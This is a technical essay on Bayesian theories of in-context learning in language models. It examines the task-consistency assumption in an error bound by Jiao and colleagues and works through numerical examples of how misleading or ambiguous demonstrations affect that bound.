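# Task consistency in theories of in-context learning: what happens when demonstrations and query do not share a task

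## Demonstrations, queries and latent tasks

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several explanations of how it works. Many of the mathematical explanations treat the examples as evidence about a hidden task and assume that the query shares that task, which need not be true of a real prompt.

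A language model computes one kind of thing. For any stretch of text it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit a very large body of text. To get an answer from the finished model, software picks a likely next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nobody tells the model which task it is doing, yet a prompt can set one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use this example:

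> Albert Einstein was German
> Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
> Marie Curie was

The first two lines of the prompt are demonstrations, input-output pairs in which the input is a name and the output is a nationality. The last line is the query, the new input that the model must answer. No line contains an instruction to name a nationality, but GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability.

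*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, made prompting with demonstrations popular. It compared prompts with an instruction only ("zero-shot"), with one demonstration ("one-shot") and with as many as fitted in the context window, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% in the three conditions. In a footnote, Brown, Mann and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises patterns from training, and researchers still disagree about this.

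In-context learning needs explaining because training does not obviously prepare a model for it. Xie and colleagues point out that pretraining never explicitly teaches a model to learn from examples, and that prompts are unlike ordinary text. A biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as a prompt listing people's nationalities would.

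### The latent task

*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the query "Albert Einstein was", by itself, could plausibly continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise", so there is no single best next word until one knows what the text is for. If the purpose is to state a profession, "a physicist" is easily the best of the three. A human reader will guess that purpose at once if the query follows "Isaac Newton was a mathematician".

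The theories turn this guess into a probability calculation. They begin with an account of where text comes from. In Jiang's (2023) *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a writer first picks an intention, with some intentions more common than others, and then produces a text that expresses it. The reader, or the language model, has access only to the text. The unobserved intention is the latent task, usually written θ. Its probability before anyone sees the text is the prior, $q(\theta)$, and its probability given the text is the posterior, $q(\theta \mid \text{text})$.

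Authors differ on what a latent task is. For Jiang it is the single, definite meaning behind a message. Xie and colleagues call it a concept and define it as the table of transition probabilities in a hidden Markov model (a process that moves at random between unseen states, each of which emits a token). Their concept for the example above covers a whole style of biography, of which the step from name to nationality is only one part. Jiang acknowledges that nobody has a list of the latent tasks behind natural language, or their priors, but argues that a model which predicts text well enough does not need one. The latent task is therefore a modelling device, and its value depends on whether it predicts what models do.

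### Bayes' rule and the averaged prediction

Bayes' rule gives the posterior. For a prompt $P$,

$$q(\theta \mid P) = \frac{q(P \mid \theta)\, q(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} q(P \mid \theta')\, q(\theta')}.$$

A task gains probability when it made the prompt likely and loses probability when it made the prompt unlikely. The prediction for an answer $y$ is then an average over tasks:

$$q(y \mid P) = \sum_{\theta} q(y \mid P, \theta)\, q(\theta \mid P).$$

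In words, the probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities under each task, weighted by the posterior probability of that task. This average does not require choosing a single task, but if the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one, the result is nearly the same as the prediction under that task alone.

When only two tasks are possible, it is easier to work with odds. The odds of task A against task B after a demonstration equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the demonstration's probability under A divided by its probability under B. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tasks are stating a profession and stating a nationality, with prior probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the query "Albert Einstein was" is equally likely under both. Suppose also that, given the name, the demonstration "Isaac Newton was a mathematician" has probability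 0.30 under the profession task and 0.01 under the nationality task. The likelihood ratio is then 30, so the odds of profession against nationality rise from 0.4/0.6, about 0.67, to 20. The posterior probability of the profession task is 20/21, or about 0.952.

Suppose that after "Albert Einstein was" the answer "a physicist" has probability 0.70 under the profession task and 0.02 under the nationality task. The probabilities for "German" are 0.01 and 0.80, respectively. Without a demonstration, the weighted average for "a physicist" is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.292. The table also shows the effect of one demonstration, and of a second one with the same ratio, such as "Marie Curie was a chemist".

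| Demonstrations | Odds, profession : nationality | Posterior of profession | "a physicist" | "German" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.400 | 0.292 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.952 | 0.668 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.998 | 0.699 | 0.011 |

One demonstration is enough to change the favoured answer. The second has little effect because the probability of "a physicist" cannot exceed 0.70, its value under the profession task.

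The ratio for a whole demonstration has two factors:

$$\frac{q(x, y \mid \theta_1)}{q(x, y \mid \theta_2)} = \frac{q(x \mid \theta_1)}{q(x \mid \theta_2)} \times \frac{q(y \mid x, \theta_1)}{q(y \mid x, \theta_2)}.$$

The first factor comes from the input alone and the second from the output paired with it. In the example, the first factor was 1 because a famous name suits either task equally well, but it can take other values. A film review, for instance, makes sentiment classification more likely than arithmetic, whatever label follows. Xie and colleagues prove that longer examples reduce the error in their setting, for a similar reason, since the inputs also carry information about the task.

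Multiplying ratios across demonstrations is exact only if the demonstrations are independent given the task. In ordinary text they are not, because each sentence depends on the one before. In Xie and colleagues' model, a delimiter such as a line break removes most of this dependence and leaves a bounded error per demonstration. The evidence in each demonstration must outweigh that error.

If it does, the wrong tasks fade quickly. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give a recent version of the result. For a large enough number $N$ of demonstrations, the gap between the model's answer and the answer under the target task is at most

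$$\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon_M.$$

The rate $\alpha$ depends on the rival task that is hardest to distinguish from the target. The constant $\beta$ combines effects that do not grow with $N$, including the prior. The term $\varepsilon_M$ measures how far the actual model departs from ideal Bayesian prediction, and adding demonstrations does not change it.

Next-token training can lead a network to Bayesian prediction because the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the text. If the text came from the two-step process, those true probabilities are the weighted average above, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to a task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this amortized inference: the model learns the inference rule once, during training, and reuses it on each new prompt without working through Bayes' rule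 over an explicit prior. The argument covers an ideally trained model. Only experiments can show how closely a real model follows it, especially on prompts unlike its training text.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a task with prior probability zero stays at zero after any number of demonstrations. Taken literally, the latent-task account explains how a model selects a task it already has but does not explain how it could learn a new one.

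Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses demonstrations to select a task it knows from pretraining, while in task learning it uses them to acquire an input-output mapping that pretraining did not favour. Under their formal test, recognition is pure if the prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels but not on how they are paired. For example, film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" suggest sentiment classification even if the labels are shuffled, and a model that knows the task can then perform it using what it learned in pretraining.

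To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels in 16 classification datasets with numbers, letters or symbols, and randomly reassigned these to the classes for every test example. Knowing what "positive" means therefore didn't help a model choose the right symbol. Small models mostly did badly, but with 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT matched their accuracy with ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues measured recognition with randomly assigned labels, and found that it stayed roughly level as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so the sizes at which learning appeared may not apply to newer models.

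The distinction between recognising a task and learning one is less firm than the names suggest. Labelling reviews 0 and 1 is a new mapping, but it is also an old task with renamed labels, and a prior broad enough to include such renamings would give it some probability from the start. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) makes the same point with formulas for artificial tasks. A predictor that memorises and one that generalises both take a posterior-weighted average, but the first has a prior over the tasks in its training set, while the second has a prior over the whole distribution from which those tasks came.

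Two predictors of the same mathematical form can use different mechanisms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers (the network design behind most language models) on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. When the set was small, the trained network identified which chain had produced the sequence and retrieved its transition probabilities from the weights. This failed on chains outside the set. When the set was large, the network instead used the sequence to estimate which symbols tend to follow the current one, which also works for unseen chains but needs a longer sequence. Gibson and colleagues traced the two behaviours to separate circuits.

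There is similar evidence from full-sized language models, though it concerns a narrower distinction. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) define recognition as identifying the set of possible labels and learning as matching inputs to labels. They found that largely different attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) perform the two functions in Llama, Qwen and Yi models. A head that matches inputs to labels could be applying a mapping the model learned in pretraining, so their result does not show how much of in-context learning is new. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the distinction the theory needs, which is whether pretraining contained the rule that generated the data. They associate the Bayesian theories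 with recognition.

*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) summarises a rival account, in which the model runs a learning algorithm such as gradient descent over the demonstrations as it processes the prompt. This account also requires the examples to come from one function. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), transformers came close to the best possible estimator on linear functions in experiments where a single function produced every output in a prompt.

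The Bayesian theories assume the same condition. Xie and colleagues generate all the examples in a prompt from one concept, Jiang gives them one intention, and Jiao and colleagues state the requirement as a formal assumption. A person writing a prompt doesn't have to meet it. Adding "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", which has a likelihood ratio of 1/30, to the Newton demonstration lowers the odds from 20 back to 0.67, their value with no demonstrations. What do these theories require of the demonstrations, and what happens when the requirement isn't met?

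## The task-consistency assumption and the proof that uses it

Jiao and colleagues write their requirement on the prompt as a numbered assumption and derive an error bound from it, so a reader can see exactly what the requirement does. They take the idea of ambiguity from Jiang, whose earlier bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, and they add allowances for unequal priors and imperfect pretraining. Their prompt has $m$ demonstrations followed by a query $x$, with delimiters (semicolons here) in between:

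$$P = x^{(1)}y^{(1)};\; x^{(2)}y^{(2)};\; \dots;\; x^{(m)}y^{(m)};\; x.$$

### Dominant task and ambiguity

For any piece of text $s$, the dominant task is the latent task with the highest posterior probability, and the ambiguity is the probability left over for all the others:

$$\theta_s = \arg\max_{\theta}\, q(\theta \mid s), \qquad A(s) = 1 - q(\theta_s \mid s).$$

In the Einstein example above, the dominant task of the bare query is nationality, with an ambiguity of 0.4. The dominant task of the Newton demonstration, taken alone, is profession, with an ambiguity of about 0.048.

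Low ambiguity means the text strongly indicates one task, which may not be the right one. This matters for the theorem because a badly misleading demonstration can have the same ambiguity as a very good one.

Ambiguity also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Suppose profession has a posterior of 0.52 and nationality 0.48. Splitting profession into "name the field" and "name the job title", at 0.26 each, makes nationality dominant, although the text has not changed. Jiao and colleagues prove that enlarging the task space never raises ambiguity, but their proof holds the posterior probabilities of the old tasks fixed, and new tasks normally take probability from old ones.

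More text usually lowers ambiguity. Jiao and colleagues show that ambiguity cannot rise on average when the added text is a random continuation of the preceding text. A particular continuation can still raise ambiguity, as "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" does after the Newton demonstration.

### The two clauses

The task-consistency assumption is Assumption 13 in the paper. Write $\theta^{(i)}$ for the task behind demonstration $i$ and $\theta^{(0)}$ for the task behind the query. The assumption has a shared-task clause,

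$$q\big(\theta^{(i)} = \theta^{(j)}\big) = 1 \quad \text{for all } i, j \in \{0, 1, \dots, m\},$$

and a dominance clause,

$$\theta_x \in \arg\max_{\theta}\, q\big(\theta \mid x^{(i)}y^{(i)}\big) \quad \text{for every } i \in \{1, \dots, m\}.$$

The task-consistency assumption is that a single latent task generates all the demonstrations and the query, and that the task most probable given the query alone is also the most probable given each demonstration alone.

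The shared-task clause applies to the distribution that prompts are drawn from and assigns zero probability to prompts that mix tasks, while the dominance clause applies to the particular prompt the model receives. A prompt can satisfy the first clause and fail the second, because a person with one task in mind can easily write a demonstration that, read by itself, looks more like a different task.

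The dominance clause is also stricter than requiring every demonstration to be evidence for the right task. Suppose the right task, profession, has a prior of 0.4 and a demonstration is 1.2 times as likely under profession as under nationality. The demonstration raises the posterior of profession to 0.44, but nationality still dominates, so the demonstration fails the clause.

### What the theorem bounds

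Without demonstrations, the ideal prediction is an average over tasks, in which the tasks other than $\theta_x$ have total weight $A(x)$. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the ideal probability for an answer is within $A(x)$ of the probability under $\theta_x$. The trained model's probability therefore differs from the probability under $\theta_x$ by at most the pretraining error plus $A(x)$.

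Theorem 17 gives the corresponding bound with demonstrations. For an answer $y$ of $r$ tokens, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data,

$$\big|\hat p(y \mid P) - q(y \mid x, \theta_x)\big| \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{|V|^{n+2}\, r}{(Nn)^{1/4}}\right) + \mathcal{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{Nn}}\right) + r\varphi + \big(e^{2n\varphi}\, c\, \varepsilon\big)^m A(x),$$

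$$\text{where} \quad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{1-A(x)}\, \max_{i}\, \frac{A(x^{(i)}y^{(i)})}{1-A(x^{(i)}y^{(i)})}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the trained model, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, $n$ is the maximum text length and $N$ is the number of training documents. The left side is the gap between the model's answer to the whole prompt and the ideal answer to the query alone under the query's dominant task.

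The first two terms on the right are the pretraining error, which is the distance between the trained model and an ideal predictor of the training text. They do not depend on the demonstrations.

The term $r\varphi$ comes from Assumption 15, which Jiao and colleagues call nearly Markov. Once the task is fixed, text before a delimiter may change the log-probability of any later token by at most $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is zero, that text affects later tokens only through the information it gives about the task. If $\varphi$ is positive, earlier demonstrations can also slightly affect each of the $r$ answer tokens in other ways, for instance through a repeated word.

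Assumption 14 gives each delimiter its own latent task, which always emits that delimiter, while ordinary tasks never emit it. (The printed formula refers to delimiter tasks in both halves, which must be a mistake.) The assumption lets the proof treat the boundaries between demonstrations as certain. It is an idealisation, because semicolons and line breaks also occur inside ordinary text. It is also hard to reconcile with the account of pretraining, in which a single task generates each whole document. Every document would then consist entirely of delimiters or contain none, so pretraining text must at least be able to switch into delimiter tasks and back.

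The last term is the remaining ambiguity about the task, which demonstrations are supposed to reduce. With no demonstrations it equals $A(x)$, and each demonstration multiplies it by $e^{2n\varphi} c\,\varepsilon$. The constant $c$ comes from the prior-balance condition, Assumption 16, under which no latent task's prior probability is more than $c$ times another's. Because the priors must add up to 1, a finite $c$ exists only if the number of tasks is finite.

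A small example shows why the theorem needs $c$. Suppose the demonstrations are "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Egypt: Cairo", and the query is "Australia:". The possible tasks are naming the capital, with a prior of 0.8, and naming the largest city, with a prior of 0.2. Each of the three cities is both the capital and the largest city, so if both tasks are equally likely to produce the country names, the prompt doesn't favor either task. The odds against "capital" therefore remain 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each of the four segments (the three demonstrations and the query) also gives odds of 0.25 on its own, but multiplying these odds gives about 0.004, because the product counts the prior four times. Here $c$ is 4, and multiplying by $c^3 = 64$ restores the correct 0.25.

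Jiao and colleagues give the condition for improvement as $\varepsilon < 1/c$. In the capitals example $\varepsilon$ is 0.3125, above the threshold of 0.25, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee of improvement. A later review, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), restates the result more carefully, requiring the whole base $e^{2n\varphi}c\,\varepsilon$ to stay below 1 as demonstrations accumulate. This is a strict requirement on the delimiters. With $c\,\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\varphi$ must be below about 0.002 for texts of up to 512 tokens, and below about one millionth for texts of up to a million tokens.

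### The size of the pretraining term

The left-hand side is a difference between two probabilities, so a bound above 1 carries no information. The pretraining term alone is far above 1 for any real language model.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch (2026)* describes research models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 10 billion training tokens and contexts as short as 512 tokens. Even with a 512-token context, $|V|^{n+2}$ is $32{,}000^{514}$, or about $10^{2316}$. The term divides this by the fourth root of the number of training tokens, which is about 316. Leaving out constants, the term is about $10^{2313}$ for a one-token answer, and reducing it to 1 would take around $10^{9263}$ training tokens.

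Larger models make it much worse. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models (2026)* lists vocabularies from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 to 201,088 for gpt-oss, but the context length matters more because it is in the exponent. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a large open-weight model, gives a vocabulary of 160,000 and a context of 1,048,576 tokens, so $|V|^{n+2}$ is roughly 10 to the power of 5.5 million. More data helps little, since DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and the fourth root of that is about 2,400.

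The term is so large because the proof uses a single-block transformer wide enough to store the next-token probabilities for every possible history separately, without relying on any regularity in language. This takes a width of order $|V|^{n+1}$. A sharper form in the appendix replaces $|V|^n$ with the number of histories that can occur, which would be much smaller if most strings of tokens were impossible. But Jiao and colleagues also assume that every token has a probability of at least some $b > 0$ after every history, so every history can occur. The hidden constant also includes a factor of $1/b$, which is at least the number of possible histories.

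The theorem also assumes that the trained model exactly minimises the training loss. The review by Jiao and colleagues adds a residual for training that stops short of the minimum, then keeps the whole pretraining error in the argument as a quantity of unknown size. This seems the sensible way to read the theorem: if a model is close to the ideal predictor on a given prompt, the other terms describe how the demonstrations should affect it. Low training loss does not guarantee this closeness, because it shows only that the average error is small on text as it usually occurs, and few-shot prompts are rare in such text.

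### From total error to one factor per demonstration

The proof, in Appendix D, goes from the model's answer to the target answer in three steps and bounds the error from each. The first step, from $\hat p(y \mid P)$ to the ideal prediction $q(y \mid P)$, adds the pretraining error. The second, to $q(y \mid P, \theta_x)$, the ideal prediction given the task, adds the error due to remaining uncertainty about the task. The third, to $q(y \mid x, \theta_x)$, removes the demonstrations and adds an error of about $r\varphi$.

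Only the middle step depends on whether the demonstrations suit the query. By the same reasoning as for the bare query, its cost is at most the total posterior probability of the wrong tasks, meaning for now every task except $\theta_x$. That in turn is at most the summed odds against the right one:

$$\sum_{\theta \ne \theta_x} q(\theta \mid P) \;\le\; \sum_{\theta \ne \theta_x} \frac{q(P, \theta)}{q(P, \theta_x)}.$$

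This bound does not account for cases where a wrong task gives the right answer. For example, if the query were "Italy:", uncertainty about whether the task is capitals or largest cities would not change the answer, because Rome is both.

Next, the proof splits the odds by segment, which requires the shared-task clause. Because one $\theta$ governs the whole prompt, the probability of the prompt under $\theta$ is a product with one factor for each demonstration and one for the query, all containing the same $\theta$. If each segment's task were drawn independently, the demonstrations would carry no information about the query's task, and the ambiguity would stay at $A(x)$ however many demonstrations there were.

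Each factor still depends on the text before it. The nearly Markov assumption removes that dependence but introduces a correction factor of $e^{2n\varphi}$ per demonstration. This factor is larger than necessary, since the correction applies token by token and the whole prompt has at most $n$ tokens. For a demonstration of 20 tokens, it should be at most $e^{40\varphi}$, which would make the requirement on the delimiters much weaker.

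The proof then replaces likelihoods with posteriors. Let $\pi_i$ be the posterior probability of $\theta_x$ given demonstration $i$ alone, and $\pi_0$ its posterior given the query alone. Each posterior contains a copy of the prior, so the product has $m$ copies too many, and $c^m$ pays for them. When there are several wrong tasks, the proof also uses the fact that, for positive numbers, a sum of products is at most the product of the sums. The result is

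$$\text{odds against } \theta_x \;\le\; e^{2nm\varphi}\, c^m \cdot \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0} \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Up to this point, the argument has not used the dominance clause. The inequality holds for misleading demonstrations as well as good ones.

Jiao and colleagues use the clause when they write each factor as $A/(1-A)$, where $A$ is the ambiguity of the demonstration. This substitution is correct if $\theta_x$ is the demonstration's dominant task, because then $\pi_i = 1 - A$. If another task is dominant, the substitution is wrong, because $1-A is that task's posterior, which is larger than $\pi_i$. The two posteriors add up to at most 1, so $\pi_i$ is below 1/2 (or at most 1/2 if the two tie for first place). The true factor $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$ is therefore at least 1, and the demonstration cannot shrink the bound.

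The converse does not hold. With three equally likely tasks, a demonstration might give the right one a posterior of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. The right task is dominant, but the factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the bound grows. Inference still moves toward the right task, because every such demonstration multiplies the odds of each rival against it by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the query gives the same three posteriors, ten such demonstrations bring the total probability of the wrong tasks down to about 0.08, while the product bound rises to about 86. The bound is loose because it replaces a sum of products with a product of sums. Where there are many rival tasks, as there surely are in natural language, a large bound therefore doesn't show that the model will do badly.

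Finally, to get the theorem's compact form, Jiao and colleagues replace every demonstration's factor with the largest one. They also raise $1/(1-A(x))$ to the power $m$, although it appears only once in the product.

### Three demonstrations, one of them bad

Take two equally likely tasks, so that $c = 1$, and delimiters that work perfectly, so that $\varphi = 0$. The query alone gives the right task a posterior of 0.6, and each of three demonstrations gives it 0.9. The query contributes odds of 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667 against the right task, and each demonstration contributes 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111. The product is

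$$0.667 \times 0.111^3 \approx 0.0009.$$

With two equally likely tasks, the product equals the exact odds, and the exact posterior of the wrong task is also about 0.0009. The compact theorem gives $\varepsilon = 0.111/0.6 \approx 0.185$ and a bound of $0.185^3 \times 0.4 \approx 0.0025$, which is a little worse but still useful.

If one demonstration gives the right task only 0.1, its factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which exactly cancels one good demonstration. The product rises to 0.074 and the exact posterior of the wrong task is 0.069, so the right task still has a probability of 93%.

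The compact theorem gives no useful bound in this case. The bad demonstration has an ambiguity of 0.1, the same as the good ones, because it points to the wrong task as strongly as they point to the right one. Putting 0.1 into the printed formula gives 0.0025 again, which is lower than the exact error probability of 0.069. This does not contradict the theorem, since the prompt breaks one of its assumptions. Using the bad demonstration's true odds of 9 instead gives $\varepsilon = 9/0.6 = 15$ and a bound of $15^3 \times 0.4 = 1{,}350$. This bound is valid but too large to be useful, because the formula treats all three demonstrations as if they were as bad as the worst.

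| Posterior of the right task from each demonstration | Product bound | Exact posterior of the wrong task | Theorem with each demonstration's ambiguity | Theorem with the worst true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.0025 | 1,350 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 486 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 1,350 |

The printed bound is the same in every row. It depends on how decisive the demonstrations are, and only the dominance clause ensures that they favour the right task. In the second row, the theorem fails because of its last simplification, since the product before that step gives an accurate answer. So Bayesian inference can still work on a prompt that breaks the assumption.

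### Dominant and intended tasks

So far "the right task" has meant $\theta_x$, the dominant task of the query alone. But a user cares about the intended task, which can differ from $\theta_x$.

Jiao and colleagues illustrate in-context learning with a prompt that gives the professions of Nikola Tesla, Isaac Newton and Marie Curie and then asks about Albert Einstein. The demonstrations show that the user wants a profession. With the invented numbers used earlier, however, the dominant task of the bare query is nationality, so the theorem's target is the nationality answer, in which "German" has a probability of 0.80. Adding profession demonstrations improves the answer for the user but moves the ideal predictor away from that target, from a distance of 0.32 with no demonstrations to 0.75 with one and 0.79 with two.

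The prompt fails the dominance clause, so again there is no contradiction. But overriding the default reading of a query looks like the most useful thing demonstrations do, and the theorem as stated covers only demonstrations that agree with that reading and increase the model's confidence in it. Whether the paper's own prompt satisfies the assumption depends on whether profession is the default reading of "Albert Einstein was".

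The proof is easy to adapt because its product bound holds for any fixed task $\theta^*$, provided that each $\pi_i$ is the posterior of $\theta^*$ and the target answer is the one under $\theta^*$. If $\theta^*$ is the intended task, the query's factor may be above 1, but good demonstrations can still outweigh it. In the Einstein example with profession as the target, the query contributes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, one demonstration contributes 1/20, and $c$ is 1.5. The bound is 0.11 after one demonstration and 0.008 after two, compared with exact wrong-task posteriors of 0.048 and 0.002. This version requires the intended task to be dominant for each demonstration but not for the query.

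The intended task must still be one of the latent tasks, since no demonstration can raise a prior of zero. Tong and colleagues point out that this is a limitation of the Bayesian account and does not prove that an actual transformer cannot do a task outside that set. They also show that the Bayesian predictor can perform some of these tasks if the demonstrations spell out intermediate steps that pretraining covered.

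### Three kinds of violation

Demonstrations can disagree with each other. For example, one line may give Newton's profession and the next Gandhi's nationality, or a few film reviews in a sentiment prompt may have the wrong label. If the demonstrations strongly indicate different tasks, no single task can be dominant for all of them, so the dominance clause fails for any query. Some factors favor one task and some favor another, as in the second row of the table, and the outcome depends on how many favor each task and how strongly.

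The shared-task clause also misdescribes how this prompt was produced, but the ideal predictor cannot account for this. If every document in its training text came from a single task, it will model the whole prompt as coming from a single task and treat the odd demonstration as an unlikely output of that task. It could do otherwise only if pretraining had included documents that switch tasks, and then the switching would be part of some latent task.

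When the demonstrations agree with each other but not with the query's dominant task, every factor is at least 1, and more demonstrations make the bound worse. In the third row of the table, the wrong task ends up with a posterior of 0.998, so the inference almost completely fails to recover the query's dominant task.

Whether it is bad for the demonstrations to determine the answer depends on what the user wants. This happens when profession demonstrations precede "Albert Einstein was", and also when a sentiment prompt labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". The arithmetic is identical in the two cases. A user who wants professions gets the intended answer from the first prompt, while an experimenter who scores the second against the true labels will record errors. If the experimenter scored against the swapped labels instead, the same answers would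 be correct.

**Correct demonstrations that suggest another task.** Each demonstration is a correct example of the intended task, but another task fits it as well or better. Suppose the user who wrote "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo", "Egypt: Cairo", "Australia:" wants the largest city. All three demonstrations are correct, and the user had one task in mind throughout, but the posterior of "capital" stays at 0.8. The model will probably answer "Canberra" instead of "Sydney".

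Read literally, Assumption 13 holds for this prompt, because "capital" is the dominant task of the query and of every demonstration. The inconsistency appears only if $\theta_x$ is replaced with the intended task. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models (2022)* treats such ambiguity as a particular concern for language models, since they can take on so many tasks from a prompt and may rely on features of the text that the user did not mean them to use. The demonstrations contain no mistakes to correct, but replacing one with "Turkey: Istanbul" would help, since Istanbul is Turkey's largest city but not its capital.

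## How earlier theories assume a shared task

Jiao and colleagues credit the shared-task clause to Jiang and introduce the dominance clause as a further requirement. Most other Bayesian theories of in-context learning include a version of the shared-task clause but nothing like the dominance clause. These theories rely on the shared task in two ways. Evidence accumulates across the demonstrations because they all bear on the same unknown, and the task inferred from them is the right one for answering the query because the query shares it.

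### One concept behind every example

Xie and colleagues generate each prompt from a single "prompt concept", $\theta^*$. For each example, they draw a starting hidden state and run the hidden Markov model under $\theta^*$ for $k$ tokens, the last of which is the output. A delimiter follows each example. They generate the query the same way but leave off its output. Each pretraining document also has one concept, but its hidden state is never redrawn partway through.

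The proof compares the prompt's probability under a rival concept $\theta$ with its probability under $\theta^*$, as an average per example:

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}}\mid\theta)}{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

Here $S_n$ is the list of $n$ examples and $x_{\text{test}}$ is the query. The likelihood ratio of the rival to the prompt concept is $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n$ has settled at −0.5 by the 20th example, the ratio is then $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.

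The proof needs the shared concept to show that $r_n$ does settle below zero. Because every example comes from $\theta^*$, the average of the log likelihood ratios approaches its expected value under $\theta^*$, and on average text from $\theta^*$ is more probable under $\theta^*$ than under any rival. This advantage must outweigh the error from the breaks between examples, a condition that Xie and colleagues call distinguishability:

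$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}} \quad \text{for every } \theta \neq \theta^*.$$

The left side sums over tokens the average log likelihood ratio in favour of the prompt concept (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL). The right side bounds the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter.

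The threshold can be high. Its start term is $\log(1/c_8)$, where $c_8$ is a lower bound on the probability of every hidden state at the start of a document. These probabilities add to 1, so with 100 hidden states $c_8$ is at most 0.01 and the start term is at least 4.6. Ignoring the delimiter term, a typical example must favour the prompt concept by more than 100 to 1. The Newton demonstration, with a likelihood ratio of 30, would be too weak. Longer examples help because each extra token can add to the left side while the right side stays fixed.

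If the condition holds, then by Theorem 1 the predictor's top answer becomes the most probable answer under $\theta^*$ as the number of examples goes to infinity, and its error rate becomes the lowest possible. The prior has no effect in this limit, provided it covers every concept. The theorem does not give the number of examples needed.

Some rival concepts may be too similar to the prompt concept to satisfy the condition. Theorems 2 and 3 cover this case. One additionally assumes that predictions vary smoothly with the concept, and the other that queries have random length. In both, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. A rival that cannot be ruled out from the examples must predict nearly the same text as the prompt concept, so confusing the two adds little error.

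The condition applies to an average over examples drawn from $\theta^*$, so it doesn't restrict any single demonstration, and some may be more probable under a rival concept. The query's own dominant task also has no role. If the prompt concept is "state the profession", the theorem's target for "Albert Einstein was" is a profession, regardless of the query's default reading.

The argument would fail if some of the examples came from another concept, because the average log likelihood ratio would then mix expectations under two concepts, and the proof would no longer show that it favours $\theta^*$. If only the query came from another concept, the posterior would still concentrate on the demonstrations' concept, so the answer would be optimal for the demonstrations' task rather than the query's.

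### Multiplying ambiguities

Jiang drops the hidden Markov models and works with any language in which a reader can usually tell what a message is meant to convey. Each message has an ambiguity $\varepsilon$, and the intention behind it has a posterior probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Jiang's $\varepsilon$ measures doubt about the intention that actually produced the message, so it differs slightly from the ambiguity $A(\cdot)$ of Jiao and colleagues, which measures doubt about the most probable task.

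By Proposition 1, two messages written independently with a common intention have a joint ambiguity of $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. Proposition 4 extends this to a prompt with an instruction, $m$ demonstrations and a query. It bounds the gap between the model's answer and the ideal answer under the common intention by the product of all $m+2$ ambiguities. If each ambiguity is 0.1, the bound with four demonstrations is $10^{-6}$.

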